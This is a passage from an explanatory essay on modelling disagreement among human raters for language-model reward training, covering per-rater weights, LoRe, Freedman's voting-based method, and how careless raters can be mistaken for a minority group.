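Suppose one function captures ordinary quality and the other captures the trait that people dispute, and each pair differs on only one of them. These weights reproduce the example raters' choices:

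| Rater | Weight on quality | Weight on the disputed trait |
|---|---|---|
| A, follows the scale | 1 | 1 |
| B, flips a coin | 0 | 0 |
| C, 30% of pairs contested | 1 | −1 |
| Leans 60/40 on every pair | 0.29 | 0.29 |

With a single trust value, C scored 0.35, which made C look partly careless. With two weights, C's weights are as far from zero as A's and differ only in direction. A rater with mild preferences still looks somewhat like B.

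*LoRe* (2025) tested this approach on PRISM, learning the basic functions from 643 people and then fitting weights for another 643. Predictions for the second group improved steadily with more examples per person, while two rival personalization methods hardly improved. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so C's reversal would need its own basic function. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) removes this restriction. In a simulation with six moral dimensions, its estimated weights ordered pairs of responses correctly 86% to 91% of the time. However, Freedman supplied the six functions, which a developer would have to learn.

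Freedman also cites a finding that ten comparisons are enough to infer a new person's weights. That may be true for useful predictions, but screening takes more. If three of the ten pairs are contested, the standard error of C's weight on the disputed trait is about 1.0, so a weight of −1 is hard to distinguish from zero. It takes about 13 contested pairs to put −1 two standard errors from zero.

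A developer with many reward functions still has to combine them to train one language model. Averaging everyone's score gaps would preserve C's influence, as BARP does by making its adjustments average zero. Freedman's method instead has the individual reward models vote on candidate responses. When the simulated voters came from a single century, four voting rules chose the same winner in seven of nine cases. When the voters came from three centuries, the rules agreed in only one of three cases, so the choice of rule can determine whose view prevails.

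Voting also restores the influence of careless raters. Freedman points out that a person's ballot depends on the direction of their weights, not their size. B's fitted weights will be small but rarely exactly zero, so B casts a full vote in a random direction unless the developer removes B first.

### Careless raters who look like a group

Raters who answer at random don't form a convincing group, because one rater's choices don't help to predict another's. But careless raters don't always answer at random. Fleisig and colleagues found that most careless raters were hard to distinguish from careful ones by their labels, and that those who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time.

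On a rating scale, raters who always answer "safe" agree perfectly with one another, but MACE can sometimes detect this habit. When Fleisig and colleagues simulated raters who always gave the most common answer, MACE identified them perfectly in the harmful-language data. In the survey data, however, using MACE did worse than removing nobody. In pairwise data, the comparable raters always pick the longer response, or paste both responses into the same chatbot and copy its choice.

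Such raters could easily be mistaken for a minority group. They agree with one another, differ from the majority and show the same pattern on new prompts, so a clustering method would tend to put them together. Screening within that cluster would then give them high competence scores, and might mark a careful rater there as careless. Known demographic groups are less vulnerable, because people with the same bad habit are usually spread across them. But a demographic group is still vulnerable if most of its members were recruited through one supplier whose workers share a shortcut.

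A developer can test a suspicious cluster of raters with the same factual questions that expose a single rater who always picks the longer response. Raters who copy a chatbot's answers would probably pass, so the developer also needs evidence besides the labels. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using records such as how long each person spent on the task.
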